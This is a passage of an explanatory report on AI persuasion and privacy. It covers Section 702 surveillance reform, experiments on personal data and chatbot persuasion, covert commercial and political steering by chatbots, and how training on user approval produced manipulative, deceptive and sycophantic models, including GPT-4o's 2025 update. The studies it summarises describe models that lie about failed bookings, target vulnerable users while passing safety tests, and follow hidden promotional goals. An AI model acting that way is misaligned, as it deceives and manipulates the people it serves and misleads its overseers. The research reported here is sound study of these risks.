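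Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, as leading the effort. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that one plan is to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. The timing matters because Baratta expects the Democratic majority elected in November to demand reforms.

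EPIC, a privacy campaign group, lists three reform bills from 2026 that would renew Section 702 with new limits: the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act. Reformers especially want agencies to get a warrant before they read Americans' communications. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also restrict purchases from data brokers. An earlier bill on purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Any of the 2026 bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

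A warrant rule would help Joan if an analyst wanted to read her emails. It might not help if a model read everybody's emails and gave the analyst only a summary, unless the law counted the model's reading as a search. Just Security wants Congress to require agencies to show that their retention, masking and querying rules still work when they use language models.

The president's rules are also changing. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework on the use of AI for national security, which left much to the agencies' discretion. Trump cancelled both on 5 June 2026 and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, but doesn't specify how. A more detailed framework of safeguards was due in September. A president could cancel even a strict framework without asking Congress,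 as Trump did with Biden's.

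## Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

Other people can get facts about Joan through court orders, data brokers and police platforms. Many people fear that whoever knows the most about her can most easily change what she thinks and does. A lender that knows she panics about money in the last week of the month should be able to write a more persuasive sales pitch than one that knows only her name.

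Some evidence that personal data makes messages more persuasive is older than language models. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailored materials changed people's behaviour more effectively, and research in which adverts matched to people's personalities got more clicks and purchases. Tailoring used to be expensive because somebody had to write each version, but a language model can write a different one for every customer.

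An AI that has someone's personal data may change their mind for reasons unrelated to the data. To measure the data's effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to the same AI with or without personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots tailored political arguments to people's stated preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they gave some people an untailored chatbot and found no significant difference between the groups.

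### An experiment with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them to take a particular side, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the control group ended at 50 and the others at 59, the effect would be nine percentage points.

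The researchers gave models personal data in three ways. In the simplest, they added the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. In the third, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The reward model was trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, and for some participants it could also use their personal details.

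None of these methods added as much as one percentage point in any of the studies. The average gain was 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect is probably real but small. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Personal data added about a twentieth of that, less than other changes did.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
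| Giving it personal data | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train it | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Replacing GPT-4o's August 2024 version with the March 2025 one | 3.50 |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted across all the models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Among commercial models alone, the trend was only 0.32 points and could have been zero. The figure is also weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any model in the experiment.

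The commercial models are hard to compare because their makers also use different post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them probably comes from post-training, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. Cheaper methods also worked. Adding a reward model took a small open-source model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A political campaign could do the same without a big budget or an AI company's permission.

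### Facts, true and false

Telling the model to use facts worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Two of the others depend on understanding the listener. In moral reframing, the model ties its case to the listener's values, and in deep canvassing, it draws out their views before it argues. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

"Facts" here means checkable claims, whether or not they are true. When told to use them, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Another AI model rated the claims, but its scores were close to those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

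The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model trying to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot might therefore get an inaccurate one without intending to.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change, so a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points.

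If these results hold outside politics, hiding Joan's messages from a chatbot would protect her privacy but leave her almost as easy to persuade. Even a model that provably couldn't read her messages could persuade her by making many claims, about a fifth of them wrong.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

All the models in that experiment date from May 2025 or earlier, so some of the findings may be out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than real campaign adverts. But the instruction to use facts, copied from the earlier experiment, no longer helped overall. It seemed to help Claude a little, but it made GPT-5 less persuasive. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage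 points when simply told to persuade them, and by 11 when told to use facts.

The plain version of GPT-5 suggested actions, such as signing a petition, unusually often. Conversations with more of these suggestions changed people's minds more, although the model may have made the suggestions to people who were already changing their minds.

Other recent work supports the idea that an AI's advantage comes from how much it can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed,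 it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

A change of opinion also doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on people's attitudes didn't predict the effects on what they did. So personal data might do little to help an AI change political opinions and still help a lender that only needs Joan to click "accept".

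Nobody appears to have repeated the personal-data comparison with newer models at a similar scale. Several smaller studies have tried it, and some found much larger effects.

### Results that point the other way

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence that personal data makes an AI more persuasive. Participants held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and employment. Compared with human debaters, GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, for example from a 50% chance to a 64% chance.

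The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it doesn't isolate the gain from personal data, though some writers treat it that way, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Even without the data, GPT-4 did somewhat better than people, although the difference was small enough that it could have been chance. Some of the 81% may therefore be due to GPT-4's debating skill. According to Yazan and colleagues, the advantage also disappeared on questions people felt strongly about.

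Rahman and colleagues made the fairer comparison, between the same AI with and without a profile of the user. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again. For half of them, the AI also had a profile that included their age, job, income, household and values, and it had to connect every reply to a fact about their life. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Participants whose profiles were used didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct, but they felt it had influenced them more.

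The AI's recommendation did not depend on the person it was advising, because the researchers rotated it through all six possible rankings. It might tell one nurse that her age and salary pointed to Company A and tell the next that they pointed to Company C. It used real evidence about the companies, but it presented people's circumstances as reasons for a conclusion it would have defended to anyone. This seems closer to manipulation than to good advice, even if every sentence was true.

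The result has limits. Nobody invested any money, and some of the extra changes didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the AI's favourite just as much without the profile as with it.

Tailoring can also make an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people an invented story about a city deciding how much money to set aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' advice. It told some participants that it would use their background to explain things, and drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. This was less persuasive than a plain, neutral version. A warm tone with praise and emojis was also less persuasive when used alone, but tailoring and warmth together were about as persuasive as the plain version.

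### A chatbot that reads the body

Data from a person's phone or watch may one day reveal to a chatbot things that the person has never told anyone. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Sensed but Not Told*, using a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the sensor readings. The participants learned this only halfway through the study.

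People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had sensor readings, and in 12 of the 46 where it did not. Before they knew about the sensors, they also rated the chatbot as more persuasive with the readings (3.75 out of 7) than without them (2.33).

This evidence is weak, partly because it comes from only 24 people. The estimated extra shift in opinion was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 1.07, so the effect could be close to zero. When the researchers removed the readings, they also removed an instruction to work out the person's state of mind and choose a suitable tone, so either change could explain the result.

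In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, but only 15% of the time when it had the instruction alone. The readings therefore affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that it understood anyone's feelings. With the sensors on, it asked fewer questions and may just have sounded more confident. The researchers could test this by giving the model someone else's heart rate. If it were equally persuasive, the effect would not depend on the participants' own readings.

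### Assistants that remember

Joan's assistant would know her from years of conversations rather than from a questionnaire or a heart-rate sensor. The closest experiment to this is another Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations; for another, it had a profile based on a long survey about their personality, life events and hobbies; and for a third, it started afresh every day.

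By the end, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent. The personal data made no detectable difference to either. The researchers also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from the AI. Participants listed uses for a household object, and some of the AI's ideas were impossible. All three groups accepted about the same number of impossible ideas. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

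On the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots were less receptive to advice than the third group. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the data can't have been the cause. But it had the same instructions for personalising replies as the survey group's chatbot, which may have made it seem presumptuous. The survey group's reluctance faded over the following days.

Memory may have had more effect on what people revealed. People in every group mentioned more personal details as the five days went on, but the increase was fastest in the memory group. People in that group didn't report being more open than the others, so they may not have noticed. This result was also exploratory. If it is right, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations will build up its record of a user faster, even if it never persuades them of anything.

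Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot with access to past conversations was no more engaging or likeable than one without it, but people were more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool. Neither study tested whether that matters when the AI is trying to change someone's mind. The DeepMind chatbot gave advice and had no side to argue for.

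### Why the results may differ

One likely reason is that personal data helps only when it is relevant to the decision. The case for higher taxes is much the same whoever is listening, so knowing someone's age doesn't add much. Whether Joan should take out a loan depends on her salary, her debts and her health. The investors' incomes affected how much risk they should take, but the hobbies in the flood study had nothing to do with flood barriers. This would explain why the political experiments found so little, and it suggests that they are a poor guide to what a lender or an insurer could do.

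Another possibility is that the profiles were too thin, since most would fit on an index card. Psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that demographic facts shouldn't help unless people care about them, and that personality or moral values would work better. Joan's messages would reveal far more than either, including whose advice she takes and which arguments have failed to persuade her. However, the survey profiles in the DeepMind study were fairly detailed and still made little difference.

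The chatbots without personal data could still learn about people during the conversation, because people explain themselves when they argue and a model can adapt to what they have just said. Hackenburg and colleagues were therefore measuring how much it helps to know things about a person in advance. If Joan tells a chatbot that she opposes a new road because of the noise, it can discuss noise barriers without having her file.

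An assistant might also be more persuasive over time, because it could wait months for a good opportunity. Nearly all these experiments involved a single conversation. But more conversations don't necessarily mean more influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

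The experiments also don't test choosing whom to approach and when, which may be the most valuable use of personal data. Researchers pay people to take part and start the conversation at a fixed point, so participants get the message whether or not the timing suits them. Suppose a loan advert works on one person in 100 in an ordinary week, but on one in ten of those who have just run out of money. A lender that could identify the second group would get ten times as many customers each time it showed the same advert. The personalisation figures above don't include this kind of gain.

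### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have given a model a comprehensive record of someone's life and then asked it to persuade that person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study that had explicitly tried even simple personalisation. Newer studies use survey data, heart rates and a few days of memory, but nothing close to Joan's ten years of messages.

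A good test would recruit volunteers who were willing to share their messages and had a real decision to make, such as whether to switch banks. Some would talk to a model given their own messages, some to a model given no messages, and some to a model given a stranger's messages but told they were the participant's. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of knowing someone from the effect of only seeming to, which the heart-rate study couldn't do. A few months later, the researchers would check what the participants had done.

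Such a study would be hard to get past an ethics board because it would try to talk people into real decisions, and the participants' messages would include the words of friends and relatives who had never agreed to take part. An AI company already stores its users' conversations and could run something similar by varying how much of their history its assistant can use. If it didn't publish the results, only the company would know how much its records help to persuade people.

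## Hidden steering by an everyday assistant: a political and a commercial experiment

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up South Africa in response to unrelated questions on the social network X. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered, then added a paragraph about "white genocide", the claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans, particularly farmers. Questions about baseball and video games got similar replies. Nolan and Smith (2025) point out in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that South African police data suggests farm attacks affect all racial groups and are usually motivated by theft.

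xAI blamed an employee for an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok how to respond on a political topic, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial...* (2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who got the same response to a photo from a dog show, thought somebody had programmed the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear too often. Without that mistake, Grok might have given its new answer only to people who asked about South Africa, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

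Joan's assistant could be much more patient than Grok. It could make brief remarks only when she mentioned a related subject, and keep doing so for years.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this kind of patient steering in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

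The secret instructions, under the heading "Private confidential goals", told the chatbot to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not to mention basic income.

Basic income looked like an easy target because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. It is also a policy an AI company might want to promote, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

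The researchers measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Eight weeks of secret arguments moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If 100 people were lined up by how much they support a basic income, with Joan in the middle, the open conversation would typically move her past about 14 of them, and the secret arguments past about one. The open conversation shifted support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the secret arguments shifted it by one point, which could easily be chance.

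### Why the secret arguments did so little

One problem was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then gave all the participants an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which helped, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

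This doesn't explain everything, because the arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. The chatbot argued its assigned side with only about half of the group. If the other half didn't move, the people it reached must have moved about twice as far as the average, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

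The researchers suggest that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a secret attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was larger, at about 0.10, among people who had given the chatbot a chance to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, though these people may have differed in other ways.

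Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain why the arguments on basic income had so little effect. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid people to discuss social media with it. It shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations more than a chatbot that gave both sides, about five times the effect of the secret arguments on basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10. In this test, though, the users had already brought up the subject.

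A company could try to gain more influence by having its chatbot raise a subject more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, participants were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment, but they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

The experiment covered only one policy, and other subjects may offer even fewer chances to steer users. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations. But a determined company could use methods the researchers didn't try, such as training the model to be more persuasive or steering it towards biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more guarded than ordinary users.

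A week before the results came out, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's impressive performance in persuasion studies had not carried over to the real world. One plausible reason is that AI has few openings to persuade people. Even so, a one-point shift, if real, could decide a close election.

### A chatbot that recommends books

Covert influence worked much better in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books shown to participants as "sponsored", so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked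 to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
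| Same, but chatbot hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat. Most of the increase came when the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

Detection accuracy is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero, which is the main reason the scores are so low. Without labels, only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 15% when it also hid its intent. As in the political experiment, hiding the intent made the chatbot less effective, reducing its gain over blind choice from about 41 percentage points to 21.

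The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but they also made the alternatives sound less appealing. They might call a sponsored novel unforgettable, warn that a rival was slow and describe another as "a historical novel set in France". Warnings and flat descriptions of the other books were more closely associated with successful steering than anything said about the sponsored ones. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. Outright false claims were rare, so a regulator who looked only for lies would miss most of the steering.

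The researchers also offered participants $1 instead of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. Another explanation is that most people didn't care much which book they got, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. People are presumably easier to steer when they don't care. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade.

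The experiment therefore provides little evidence about expensive purchases. It also covered only one shopping session, and sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser could pick books that suited each reader, which might make the chatbot even more persuasive.

### Steering a choice the user has asked about

The most likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that the shoppers had asked for advice on the choice the chatbot was steering, so it didn't have to wait for an opening or change the subject. It could also decide how to describe each book. The shoppers had no firm opinion of most of the books, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. They then chose immediately, before the chatbot's influence could fade. The political chatbot had to argue against a view people already held, and a survey might not measure the effect until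 weeks later.

Since the experiments differed in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference mattered. The social media test does suggest that it matters a lot whether the subject is already under discussion. A more direct test would give a chatbot the same secret political instructions and compare people who ask it how to vote with people who don't.

If this explanation is right, Joan's assistant is unlikely to change her politics through occasional remarks while she plans a holiday. It is much more likely to sway her choice when she asks which nicotine gum to buy or whether to take out a loan, and a suggestion she asked for would not make her suspicious.

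Purchases are the clearest case. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently encouraged it. The test did not measure what people bought.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option, such as an excessive purchase, about six times in ten when the assistant was secretly set up to promote it, compared with about three in ten when it was set up to help. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't increase these switches. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

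People can also act on an AI's financial advice with their own money. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some participants in a survey of about 4,000 Americans spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. It generally told them to cut back, and the advice affected both their planned and actual spending. Unlike this assistant, one provided by a lender might have a hidden motive.

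The evidence on health is weaker. In a study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether assistants with a hidden goal influenced people more than one-sided information cards did. In the financial task, the assistants reversed more people's views on how to split an investment than the cards did, and got more people to stake a small bonus on it. In the health task, choosing a food supplement, an assistant reversed more preferences than the cards only if the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. The assistants made no significant difference to whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The funds and supplements were invented, so the study doesn't show what would happen if Joan asked about treatment for a real illness.

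People rarely ask chatbots how to vote. According to Anthropic figures cited by the basic-income researchers, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. The researchers expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot mostly have settled views. But someone who asks which candidate for county judge to support may have no view, and might be as easy to steer as someone choosing a book.

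### Labels and warnings

The usual safeguard against hidden advertising is to make companies disclose it. In the bookshop experiment, the labels and warning together reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so the comparison is reliable only if the two groups were similar.

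Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. A label on a search page shows people which result to distrust. In a chat, the chatbot that promotes the sponsored book also describes the competing ones, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the chatbot is deliberately making the others sound dull.

A warning worked better in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on people's beliefs by about half. Mentioning selective information may have helped by telling people what to look for. They may also have had existing opinions to rely on, which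 the book buyers mostly lacked. Testing the same warning on shoppers would help show which explanation is right.

Users can also change how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. This may work because a table makes the model give the same details, such as the price, for every option. A table wouldn't help if the model left out the best option, and a company could presumably train its model to promote sponsors in tables too.

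### Could an outsider catch it?

Labels and warnings from a company work only if the company admits what it is doing. The basic-income researchers suggest that outside auditors could look for secret political steering by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more one-sided. But the researchers' own chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so an auditor who averaged its answers might have found no bias. A company could also try to recognise auditors' accounts and give them honest answers.

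An auditor who knew which products were sponsored could count how often the shopping assistant recommended them. In the experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so a rate well above 20% would have been suspicious. In a real shop, a high rate would be weaker evidence of steering, because the sponsored products might be better.

After the South Africa episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, and promised to stop employees from changing it without review. Two months later, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", apparently after further changes, and xAI removed an instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt lets people criticise it, but they still have to trust xAI to use the published version. A company can also train a preference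 into a model without mentioning it in the prompt.

Salvi and colleagues propose separating product recommendations from commercial goals. For example, one system could choose what to recommend without access to the list of sponsors, and another could display adverts beside its answer. An inspector with access to the software could check that the first system never receives the list. The inspector would also have to check that system's training, because a model trained to favour a sponsor could do so without the list.

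## How training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books and argued about basic income had instructions to do so. A model can also become manipulative without such instructions if its training rewards whatever users like. ChatGPT's users, for example, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, and OpenAI can train the next version to write more replies like the popular ones. This feedback is free and often useful. But a model can earn more approval by changing the users who judge its answers, as well as by improving the answers.

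### The incentive to change the user

Suppose Joan talks to her assistant every week about her plan to open a café. Let sₜ be her state at the start of week t, meaning her beliefs, mood and habits, and let aₜ be the assistant's reply. The reply affects her state the following week:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The reward R is the approval that a reply earns, which depends on both the reply and Joan's state. Over n weeks the total is:

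total reward = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

Each reply affects this total through the approval it earns now and through its effect on Joan's later states. A system that maximises the total will therefore favour replies that make Joan easier to please. The formula does not measure whether the café is a good idea.

Suppose the plan is bad, and the assistant can either tell her so or flatter her. Her chance of clicking thumbs-up might be:

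| Joan's state | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 50% |
| Reliant on praise | 30% | 90% |

Joan starts out independent, but one flattering reply makes her reliant on praise. If the assistant is honest for all ten weeks, the expected total is 6 thumbs-up. If it flatters her every week, the expected number is 0.5 in the first week and 0.9 in each of the other nine, or 8.6 in total. Flattery therefore earns more approval over the ten weeks, even though Joan preferred honesty at the start.

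A system trained to maximise only the next thumbs-up would stay honest here, because 60% is more than 50%. Current training mostly rewards short-term results, so it gives a model little reason to spend months manipulating someone. But the model can still exploit weaknesses that people already have. If Joan had relied on praise from the beginning, flattery would have earned more approval than honesty in the first week. Short-term training can also reward a model for changing people quickly, for example by giving Joan a false belief that lasts just long enough for her to click.

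### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear laboratory demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the model on both, and repeated the process.

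Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Some simulated users wanted support for a bad habit, such as gambling, and the model learned to encourage them. In another task, the booking software always failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether they still wanted to visit New York in bad weather.

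In a third task, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This task most closely matches the formula above, because the model got higher ratings by changing what users did before they rated the rest of the conversation.

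Most people wouldn't approve of a chatbot encouraging their gambling, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment in which only some users, called "gameable", would reward harmful replies. The model received a profile of each user, labelled "AI Memory", which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

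The model could identify gameable users without a clue as obvious as the word "gullible". In one follow-up test, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour. In another, the initial information was identical for both groups, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which made the pattern easier to learn.

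No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how many users would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues point to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues that did involve real people. In that study, models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### Remedies that partly worked

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

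They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the manipulative model scored the same as the original. The model will behave well with a tester who doesn't resemble the targeted users.

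The model's written reasoning wasn't much help either. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an inspector who took it at face value would have been reassured.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it more sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training it scores replies on several qualities, including whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

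The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger, validated people's doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests had good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it. Four employees told The New York Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had been increasing.

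Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them. The company says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

On the Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users said.

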